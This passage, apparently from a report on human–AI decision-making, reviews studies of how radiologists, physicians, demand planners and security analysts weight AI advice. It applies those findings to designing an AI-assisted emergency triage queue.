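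A ranking can also influence people by changing how they go through the queue, an effect that studies of single cases miss. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case at a conference with a senior colleague. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each examination, the radiologists could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI support.

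The AI tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations as "normal", and the tag appeared in the worklist before a radiologist opened the images. Radiologists could also use the viewer to list only the tagged examinations and read them one after another. Some did this and then switched back to their usual software for the rest.

Their reasons were partly practical. At first, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images together, which would have helped with suspicious cases, and notes made in one program didn't display properly in the other at a conference. But as a result of their choices, whether a woman's mammograms were read with AI depended on the AI's own output. The researchers hadn't expected this, and it spoiled their planned comparison. Without adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.0 without it. After the researchers adjusted for the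 tag and for which radiologists did the reading, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7.

A triage department could run into the same problem if nurses use the AI screen for patients near the bottom of its list but go back to the ordinary screen for anyone who looks ill. A simple comparison of the two screens would then mostly reflect differences between the patients.

It is harder to say whether the tag also made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. But a normal mammogram is quick to read anyway, and the study had no reading times from the usual software for comparison.

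Radiologists sent 5.2% of the examinations tagged as normal to a conference when they used the AI viewer and 5.1% when they didn't, so the tag doesn't seem to have stopped them from raising suspicions. But they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations with the viewer and 25 among 107,164 without it, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. They may have overlooked cancers in examinations that the AI had called normal, or they may have moved the odd-looking ones to their usual software. With so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

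The software also showed an alert, with the suspicious area marked, if a radiologist called an examination unsuspicious and the AI considered it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Some of those rejections were probably correct, but in others the radiologist may have missed a cancer by giving the AI too little weight. Eisemann and colleagues expect to find out which through two to three years of follow-up.

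### How the same AI can push readers in either direction

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), two radiologists read each of 758 mammography examinations from a Swedish hospital, first without AI and then, after six weeks, with an AI's score and markings on the image. Half of the examinations were from women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years.

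At least one radiologist flagged 59% of the examinations without AI and 46% with it. The AI alone flagged 36%, so the radiologists moved about 55% of the way from their own rate to the AI's. This resembles a weight of advice of 0.55, although it describes their overall rate rather than individual decisions.

After discussion, they missed 23 more cancers than before and wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The share of correct decisions rose from 74% to 80%, but on this set of mammograms the AI made things worse if missing a cancer is more than about three times as bad as wrongly recalling a healthy woman, as most people would say it is.

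The AI influenced the readers most when the images were ambiguous. One reader changed from flagging to not flagging in 30% of the cases they had first rated 3 out of 5, and the other did so in 48%. Both rarely changed their minds about cases they had rated 4 or 5, and they changed less often when an image had several signs of cancer. These professionals, like the online workers in earlier experiments, deferred more when their own evidence was weaker.

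Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the AI, since a radiologist who reads the same mammogram twice, six weeks apart, won't always give the same answer. But inconsistency alone should produce changes in both directions, and the two readers together dropped 168 flags and added only 6. A bigger worry is that the AI session always came second, after the readers had worked through a set with many cancers. Only three readers took part, and two of them were authors of the study.

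The drop in cancers found may not carry over to ordinary screening. The study's readers had become unusually suspicious, presumably because they noticed how many of the women had cancer, while the AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The readers flagged 84% of the cancers without AI and the AI alone flagged 69%, so moving toward the AI would lower the number they found. Other radiologists had flagged only 64% when they read the same mammograms years earlier in normal screening, so moving toward the AI could have raised the number they found.

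Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a randomized trial within Sweden's screening programme, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial, whose final results came out in January 2026, assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, in which the AI's score helped decide whether one or two radiologists read the images.

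Radiologists using AI could detect more cancers overall but overlook some they would otherwise have found. Overlooked cancers tend to appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The best estimate is a 12% decrease, but the trial can't rule out an increase of up to about 18%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

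MASAI changed both what radiologists saw and how many of them read each examination, so it does not measure how much weight they gave the AI. Some of them may well have followed it when it was wrong, but any harm this did was smaller than the benefit from the rest of the arrangement, at least for finding cancer. None of the other medical studies here comes as close to showing whether patients are better off with the whole system, which is the first thing a hospital would ask.

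### When clinicians follow too closely and too little

Clinicians are most likely to give an AI too much weight when they find the case ambiguous and the AI's answer is definite. This was true of most of the written cases for early-stage residents, but mainly of the mammograms they had rated 3 for the Swedish readers. A clinician's general experience is therefore a poor predictor of overreliance, which depends on whether the clinician knows how to interpret something the particular patient shows.

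Clinicians are more likely to discount an AI's advice when they have already formed a view and the AI contradicts it with evidence they can't see. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment adjusted their assessments too little in such cases, and the German radiologists may have done the same when they rejected alerts. Clinicians can also miss good advice by never asking for it, as some of the doctors with access to GPT-4 may have done.

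The Swedish readers' results also give reason to expect nurses to follow the AI's order among level-3 patients. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that nurses will adjust their judgment too little when the AI singles out a patient they have just assessed as stable, although radiologists usually have more time per case than triage nurses.

### What a planted error can show about daily practice

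Planting errors in an AI's advice lets researchers study the effect of wrong advice without waiting for the AI to fail. Because they randomly assign who sees the errors, even a trial with 44 physicians can show that wrong advice lowers scores. The trial can't show how often this would happen in a hospital, because the researchers also chose how often the AI would be wrong.

If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score on a case by 28 points, as the trial in Pakistan implies, then errors in half of the cases lower the average score by 14 points. If a hospital's AI made such errors in one case out of 20, the average loss would be 1.4 points, and correct advice would only have to add about 1.5 points on each of the other 19 cases to make up for it. But an average is the wrong measure if an error leads to a patient's death, so a hospital would also need to know which patients the errors affect.

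The 28 points may not carry over either. A real AI tends to fail on difficult cases, many of which a doctor might have got wrong without advice. Researchers who plant an error in an easy case can therefore cause a mistake the doctor wouldn't have made, which exaggerates the harm per error. Sánchez classes the trial's result as a signal that needs confirmation, not a demonstrated effect.

On the other hand, people in an experiment full of errors have many chances to notice that something is wrong. In Germany, radiologists using the AI viewer found a cancer in about one of every 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each one, so a radiologist would read tagged examinations for about 84 hours for every cancer found. An experiment with six cases in 75 minutes can't test whether anyone stays alert for that long.

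## Evidence from forecasting and security operations

Demand planners reviewed computer-generated forecasts long before triage nurses had AI rankings. Software predicts how many units of each product will sell, and the planner accepts or changes the number. Researchers can later compare both numbers with actual sales to see whether each change helped. They can rarely do the same in an emergency department, because they seldom learn what would have happened to a patient in a different place in the queue.

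### Which adjustments to a forecast helped

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes. Forecasters at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The four forecasters at a national retailer changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

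At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a forecaster needs a good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event, to risk a large change, whereas many small changes are just tweaks.

Lowering a forecast helped much more often than raising it. Over a third of the increases at these three companies went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 200 to 230 and the product sells 190. If the companies had allowed only decreases, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

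Some of that 20-point gain may come from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast of 60 for a product that sells 20 is off by 200%, but a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, so this measure penalizes overestimates more than underestimates.

When the retailer's forecasters raised a forecast, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would keep the product from running out, and calling that number a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin recommend estimating the most likely demand before allowing for the cost of running out.

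Companies ultimately want profit rather than accuracy. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a field experiment covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants at a chain that sells spare parts. Letting merchants override the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone, though more accurate forecasts did not necessarily increase profit.

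Larger datasets give a less favorable picture of planners' accuracy. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, and raising a forecast was again more likely than lowering it to reduce accuracy. The paper found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

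The same pattern appeared when planners adjusted AI forecasts instead of statistical ones. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI forecasts for a European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners made many large increases to the forecasts, which were often inaccurate, and fewer large decreases, which were generally more accurate. On average, their adjustments did not improve accuracy.

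The direction of these errors probably doesn't carry over to triage, since nurses aren't under pressure from marketing to move patients up the queue. The size of a change may be more informative. A nurse who moves a patient from thirteenth to first has probably seen something specific, while one who swaps sixth and seventh may just be making a minor adjustment.

### Planners' reactions to an AI and to an older model

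Planners also change forecasts more in response to poor performance when the forecasts come from an AI rather than a traditional model. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect both in two laboratory experiments and in about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching from a traditional model to an AI system. The type of algorithm had no significant direct effect on how much people changed its forecasts in the laboratory, but at the retailer, people changed the AI's forecasts more.

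The laboratory results are better evidence about the effect of the AI label than the retailer's results, since planners at the retailer may have made larger changes only because the new system was unfamiliar. If triage reviewers react as the laboratory participants did, a bad mistake will reduce the AI ranking's influence more than an equally bad mistake will reduce the rule-based list's.

McKinley and colleagues also found that people changed the forecasts less as the algorithm improved. Planners see how each forecast turns out, so they have a chance to learn how much weight to give the software. The students who discussed questions with an AI assistant got no feedback.

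### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

A planner's main advantage over the software is private information, meaning relevant facts that the software doesn't have, such as a supplier's strike or next week's half-price offer. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested how well people use this advantage. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions.

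The researchers expected participants to use what they call naïve advice weighting, and found that they tended to do so. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and use about the same weight whether or not they know something valuable:

**final forecast = (w × algorithm's forecast) + ((1 − w) × own forecast)**

People stayed too close to the algorithm's prediction when their private information was valuable and moved too far from it when it wasn't, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

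Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 400 pots of yogurt next week, and the planner always gives the algorithm's forecast and their own guess a weight of 0.5 each. In an ordinary week, the planner knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. The planner guesses 360, so the final forecast is 380. If the algorithm already makes the best use of the sales history, the planner has given it too little weight and moved the forecast 20 pots away from the best estimate.

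Suppose the planner knows that a half-price offer will add 200 sales, but the algorithm has no data on offers. The planner's forecast is 360 + 200 = 560, and averaging it with the algorithm's 400 gives 480. The best estimate is 400 + 200 = 600, so the shop will probably run out if it stocks 480. The algorithm's weight of 0.5 is now too high, but no weight between 0 and 1 would give 600, because both forecasts are below it.

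The planner can't solve this by finding a better constant weight. Say the planner's forecasts of ordinary demand typically differ from the algorithm's by 60 pots, with no tendency to be higher or lower, and one week in ten has an offer that adds 200. The average squared error that the planner's method adds is

**((1 − w)² × 60²) + (w² × 200² ÷ 10)**

The first part comes from the planner's own errors, and the second from giving weight to the algorithm's forecast, which doesn't account for the offer. The sum is smallest when w is 0.47, which gives a typical added error of 44 pots. Using the best weight for each kind of week, 1 in ordinary weeks and 0.08 in offer weeks, reduces that error to 18. Using the algorithm's forecast unchanged in ordinary weeks and adding 200 in offer weeks reduces it to zero, assuming the planner is right about the 200.

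Algorithms don't always make the best use of their data. If the planner's reading of the same sales history also contains useful information, it makes sense to average the two forecasts of ordinary demand. But the planner should add the whole effect of the offer after averaging.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a forecast. Prediction error fell by 25%. A planner who sees the list of inputs can tell whether the algorithm already accounts for offers or whether to add their effect. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This cut the error by 34%.

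*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that the company ask people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, this question leads to more accurate predictions because people make random errors. In the yogurt example, the planner would answer "200 more", and the error in guessing 360 would not enter the calculation.

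Companies can also save time by involving planners less. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) introduces a method that minimizes planners' involvement and performs about as well as more traditional methods. In an online experiment, the method improved planning-time efficiency by 38%.

A nurse who used naïve advice weighting would rank the man with blue lips too low. On seeing him, the nurse would put him first, but the AI ranking puts him thirteenth. Giving the AI ranking a weight of 0.33 would put him fifth, even though the model had no information about his lips. Average weights, such as those in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, can't reveal this problem.

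### Forecasters with language models

Forecasters can question a language model and argue with it, which they can't do with a column of predicted sales. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants, one designed to give high-quality advice and the other designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the usual frequency of the event in question. Each assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group that used a less advanced model. In one analysis that took account of outliers, the gain from the assistant designed to give high-quality advice was 41%.

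Even a deliberately flawed assistant was therefore better than the control group's model. People may have taken useful facts from the conversation and rejected the numbers, or thought about the question for longer, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the assistant's bad advice. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement.

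How people used the assistant mattered a great deal in a pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). Students and other adults in Berkeley forecasted events that people were also betting on in a prediction market, where prices reflect the bettors' estimates. The table shows Brier scores, the average squared error of the probabilities, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 25.

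| Forecasters | Number of people | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | – | 5.5 |

The average score of the 42 people who had an AI works out at about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 without one (lower is better). Nine of the 42 did better than the models, and nine apparently did worse than guessing. Ming's notes suggest that people who only checked a guess with the AI used it to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it, so forming an opinion first did not protect them.

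However, Ming didn't assign anyone a way of working. The nine who worked through questions with the AI were also more curious and intellectually humble than the others, so they might have done well anyway. The questions were also live, and anyone who copied the market's price would have scored about 3.5. It's too early to train people in one style based on these results, but they justify a randomized version, which Ming is preparing.

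Combining human and model predictions mechanically doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which combining the best person's predictions with the best model's did worse than using that model alone. Averaging more models or more people didn't beat that model either. The researchers knew which model was best only after the results came in, but a planner has to choose in advance. They also note that people might gain from working with a model before they answer.

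### How a security queue gets its order

A security operations center, or SOC, watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Many of the alerts it reviews come from detection rules, which create an alert with a severity level when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a laptop contacting an address that malware uses. Learned models can then filter out alerts that look harmless, score the rest, and group those that seem to belong to the same attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on these steps and on language models that help analysts investigate.

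The order of the steps matters because an analyst can disagree with a low score but can't correct a filter that has already removed the alert from the queue.

Real attacks are rare among alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or 10 in 100,000, were linked to a true attack. A model that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only roughly 1 in 100 of its warnings would be real, so an analyst would be right to doubt most of them.

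Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope with long streams of mostly harmless alerts by skimming for high severity, relying too much on the severity scores in their tools, and suppressing whole categories of alerts. An attacker who sets off only low-severity alerts can then go unnoticed. The evidence is a qualitative study of analysts, so it doesn't measure how often they skim or how much weight they give a score.

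Experiments on working analysts are scarce. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues classify only a small part of their 87 core studies as evidence from live operations. Many others test models on public datasets, which can show how well a model sorts alerts but not what analysts do with its answers. Ndichu and colleagues also separate peer-reviewed field studies from vendor and preprint evidence, where they place a randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot. Random assignment makes the trial more convincing, but the vendor still has an interest in the result.

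### CVSS beside EPSS

Teams that fix software flaws have a clearer pair of rankings. CVSS, the published formula described earlier, scores how severe a flaw is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a learned model, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains both and publishes new EPSS scores every day. A flaw's CVSS base score usually stays the same, but its EPSS score can jump when someone releases working attack code.

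Suppose a team has time to fix one of three flaws today.

| Flaw | CVSS score | EPSS estimate | Affected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 0.5% | Isolated test server |
| B | 7.5 | 60% | Public web server |
| C | 8.8 | 3% | Internal payroll server |

If CVSS ranks three flaws in the order A, C, B and EPSS ranks them in reverse, averaging their places leaves all three tied. Averaging fails here because CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. A severe flaw may attract no attackers, so the two scores can disagree without either being wrong.

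The team can't just multiply the two scores either. CVSS doesn't measure the organization's losses, so a 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5. EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere, not on this server. The team has to supply the missing facts itself. In this example, it should probably fix B first. If it knows that the vulnerable feature is switched off on the web server, it should fix C first instead.

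EPSS has used the components of the CVSS score among its inputs, so a flaw that anyone can attack over the internet may rank high on both lists partly for the same reason.

A team can fix every flaw above a CVSS threshold, sort flaws by EPSS, or use EPSS to order only those above the threshold. The survey's account of skimming suggests that busy analysts will mostly follow whichever score their screen is sorted by. But this is an inference from how people handle alerts, not a measurement of the weight they give CVSS and EPSS.

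### An AI companion in a university's security center

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) records in detail what analysts did with an AI's verdicts. Two researchers worked as analysts at a large university's SOC for about 14 months and built an AI companion there. For each alert, it looks up evidence in the center's systems and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six other experienced analysts chose to use it, on a total of 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026.

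The analysts reused some or all of the companion's text in 91% of their final reports. They kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%, so counting reused text would have overstated how often they accepted the companion's judgment. They also tended to either keep a draft almost unchanged or rewrite it.

The study's totals imply the following final verdicts.

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
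|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 alerts) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 alerts) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

When analysts disagreed with the companion, they usually treated the alert as less serious than it did, often with good reason. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign involved the same sign of a "tunnel", a connection that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on a university network set up tunnels all the time, but the companion had no way to look this up.

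In one of the seven direct conflicts, the companion was clearly mistaken: it reported a known piece of malware as if it had been found on the computer, when the alert had only linked to it as background reading. The other six were judgment calls. In a separate case, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The analysts did catch mistakes, but they accepted all 38 benign verdicts in the table, so the results are less reassuring about missed attacks. Those verdicts may all have been correct, which would have left the analysts no missed attacks to catch. Even if one benign verdict in 100 hid a real attack, a set of 38 would contain no hidden attacks about two times in three.

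Nobody recorded what the analysts thought before they saw the draft or independently investigated the same alerts, so the 67% measures how often they agreed with the draft, not how much it influenced them. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the companion. To find out whether analysts would catch a false "benign", researchers would have to plant some, as the trial in Pakistan did with wrong diagnoses.

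The evidence that the companion saves time is mixed. Its three main users said it did, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at about 30% to 50%. The system recorded how long alerts took with the companion, but the times without it are the analysts' own estimates. One of the three estimated that, without the companion, a routine alert took 8 minutes and a complex one 20 to 30. That analyst's median time with it was 20.6 minutes.

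One analyst eventually told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." An analyst who always uses the Companion makes no unassisted decisions to compare with the assisted ones.

### What feedback, rarity and private information mean for weighting

The three kinds of reviewer differ in what they can learn from experience and in what they know that the software doesn't.

| | Demand planner | Security analyst | Triage nurse |
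|---|---|---|---|
| When the right answer arrives | Days or weeks later, for most products | Possibly never, if an attack stays hidden | Sometimes the same day, often never for patients who go home |
| How common serious cases are | Useful sales data arrive all the time | About 1 alert in 10,000 at one large SOC | Far more common than attacks among alerts |
| Typical private information | Offers, strikes, a customer's plans | What is normal on this network | How the patient looks and sounds |

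A company with years of sales figures can calculate how much weight its planners' judgment deserves. It can compare each changed forecast with the original and find, for example, that changes for promotions help while other increases do harm. To do this, it must record why planners made each change. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% said their company recorded these reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

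Security analysts can't rely on the same method. At 50 alerts a shift and one attack per 10,000 alerts, an analyst would see a real attack about once in 200 shifts. An analyst who accepted every benign verdict from the AI would almost always be right, but so would one who ignored the AI and called every alert benign. Experience will therefore make the AI's benign verdicts seem reliable even if it misses half of the attacks. Analysts have to use tests with known attacks, rather than their impression of how often the AI is right, to decide how much weight a benign verdict deserves.

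A triage nurse gets more feedback than the analyst but much less than the planner. A hospital sees enough serious cases to estimate the AI's accuracy from its records, though no single nurse sees enough outcomes to do so. The hospital could then tell nurses how much weight they should usually give the AI ranking, which would be more reliable than leaving each nurse to work it out.

That usual weight should apply only when the nurse has nothing to add. If a patient's lips are blue and the model has no data on appearance, the nurse should move the patient all the way up instead of compromising with the ranking. But people can believe they have useful private information when they don't. The planners who changed forecasts because of irrelevant cues presumably thought they were improving them, and a nurse's vague feeling about a patient could reflect early deterioration or nothing at all.

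## When to show the AI ranking: before, after or never

The nurse in the example has both rankings on the screen from the start of the shift, but a hospital could instead show the AI ranking before the nurse looks at a patient, with the chart, or only after the nurse has recorded an answer. It could also never show the nurse the AI ranking and use a fixed rule to combine that ranking with the nurse's judgment.

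| Sequence | Independence | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The nurse reads each chart already knowing the AI's answer | Shortest, but not by much | Good if the AI is more accurate than the nurse, though more of its errors get through |
| Everything at once | Probably much the same, because a rank is quicker to read than a chart | Similar | Similar |
| Reviewer first | The first answer is independent, but the final one is only partly so | The same or somewhat longer | Nurses catch more of the AI's errors and ignore more of its good advice |
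| No display | Neither judgment influences the other | Often takes a second person's time | Usually better than AI advice, but worse when the AI is wrong |

Experiments rarely separate the first two rows, because they usually show the AI's answer and the case together, and people can read either one first. In a real queue, showing the AI ranking first may also change how the nurse works through it, as the "normal" tag did for some of the German radiologists.

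### Diagnosis with the AI first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two of these sequences. They gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with help from a version of GPT-4 customized for joint diagnosis. One group of 27 could see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google, and then pasted the case and their answer into the system. It returned its own analysis, a comparison of the two answers and a critique of each diagnosis, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

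Physicians scored 85% on average with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 16.

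The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The rise to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. Those physicians may also have put less effort into an answer they could revise later. However, doctors in an earlier trial with the same cases scored 74% without AI, so the first answers don't seem to have been unusually careless.

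The AI averaged 87% on its own. If an AI is that accurate, any sequence that makes physicians follow it more will tend to raise their scores. The trial doesn't show which sequence is better when the AI is wrong. Physicians who saw the AI's answer second did better on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases after seeing it, but worse in 12.

Physicians averaged 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with the AI second, a difference that could also be due to chance. Six people in the AI-second group had not always followed the instructions. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds, 15% longer than the AI-first group, but Everett and colleagues only made this comparison after the trial.

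Asking the physician first also changed the AI's answer. The AI had instructions to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but it received both at once. For a sample of 29 cases from each group, Everett and colleagues compared the AI's lists with physicians' first answers to the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received them, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

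This is false corroboration again, because the AI seems to confirm the physician's view when it is partly repeating it. In the AI-second group, 97% of physicians said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives anything from the nurse. An ordinary scoring model that uses the nurse's ESI level as an input has the same problem, since its ranking depends on the judgment it seems to confirm.

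### Reading X-rays in one step or two

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier experiments that asked people to answer before seeing a computer's advice mostly used laypeople and had mixed results. Green and Chen (2019) found that requiring people to make a prediction first improved accuracy only marginally. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that it made people rely less on wrong AI advice, but another experiment that year found no effect on anchoring or accuracy. Making people request the AI's help or wait for it to load reduced reliance and improved performance, but people took longer to decide.

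Fogliato and colleagues then asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to decide which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray (one step). The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the predictions and could revise their answers (two steps).

When the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group reported it 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. The AI flagged a finding only if its confidence was at least 60%, so we can also compare findings just below and just above that cutoff. Across the cutoff, the share reported rose from 20% to 48% in the one-step group and from 25% to 40% in the two-step group. The two-step group hardly ever revised its answers, so something other than the flag must have caused most of its 15-point rise. The one-step group's rise was 13 points larger,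 and that difference is a better estimate of the flag's influence than the full 28 points.

This influence was mostly on less serious findings. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups' rates were 67% and 65%, but for other flagged findings they were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully when an error would have been dangerous. If nurses do the same, the AI ranking will affect the order of stable patients more than that of patients who are obviously very ill. Fogliato and colleagues compared findings by seriousness after seeing their main results, so this evidence is weaker.

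Overall accuracy was 91% in the one-step group and 90% in the two-step group, compared with 94% for the AI alone. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, the one-step group was more accurate than the two-step group when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). The study had only 19 participants, so these results don't show that either sequence is more accurate overall.

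### The costs of answering first

Answering first doesn't always take longer. The radiologists spent about 190 seconds per X-ray on average in both sequences. But diagnosis slowed by 15% among the physicians who followed instructions. If triage slowed by as much, a nurse who spends a minute on each of 14 patients would need about two more minutes.

Reviewers may still dislike the extra step. When radiologists rated whether the AI made them faster on a seven-point scale, the two-step group averaged 2.5 and the one-step group averaged 4.2. The two-step group also found the AI useful for 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the one-step group, although this difference could be due to chance.

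A nurse who knows that the AI ranking will appear next may also enter any answer just to see it. The log would then show an independent judgment that the nurse never made. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol that would make this harder by hiding the AI's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. A triage nurse couldn't write all that for every patient, but could do it for a few difficult ones.

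People may also stick to a first answer because they have already given it. The two-step radiologists revised only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to reopen a task they have finished or reverse a decision. Answering first can therefore lead people to discount the AI instead of over-weighting it, and may make them too confident. When the radiologists reported something the AI had not flagged, the two-step group wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the one-step group, though these rates varied a lot from person to person.

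Other professionals have been more willing to revise. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final one. Their average weight of advice was 0.51, and they moved toward the AI whether or not this improved their answer. In the diagnosis trial, 14 physicians in the AI-second group did not converse with the AI beyond the required steps, but all 14 changed something in their answers.

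The type of answer may explain the difference. The radiologists had to reverse a yes or a no, while the pathology experts could move partway toward the AI and the physicians could replace one diagnosis on a list. Nurses can also make small changes, such as moving a patient up a few places, so they may revise more readily than the radiologists did. The pathology experts moved further toward the AI under time pressure, which supports the prediction that nurses will stay closer to the AI ranking on busy shifts, even if they answer first.

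### Combining judgments without showing the AI's answer

A hospital doesn't have to rely on the nurse to weigh the AI's answer correctly. *Beyond AI advice* tests a method called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

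The paper compares this with ordinary AI advice using two rates. The hit rate is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong. The false-alarm rate is how often they switch when the AI is wrong and they are right.

Suppose a nurse is right about 70% of patients and the AI about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 patients, both are right about 56, only the nurse is right about 14, only the AI is right about 24, and both are wrong about 6. If the nurse sees the AI's answers, the number of correct final answers is

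**56 + 14 × (1 − false-alarm rate) + 24 × hit rate**

Across the paper's ten datasets, the hit rate averaged 34% and the false-alarm rate 20%. At those rates, the nurse gets 56 + 11.2 + 8.2, or about 75, answers correct, which is better than the nurse alone but worse than the AI alone. A nurse as reluctant to switch as the two-step radiologists, with both rates at 5%, would get only 70.5 correct.

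With the hybrid confirmation tree, a second nurse judges the 38 patients on whom the first nurse and the AI disagree. If the second nurse is also right 70% of the time, the total is

**56 + 14 × 0.7 + 24 × 0.7 = 82.6**

This is too optimistic, because cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. In the datasets, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. With those rates, the total falls to 79.6. The tree still beats AI advice by about 4 points, close to the paper's average of 4.45, but it no longer beats the AI alone. A single nurse who saw the AI's answers could do as well if the hit rate rose from 34% to about 52%.

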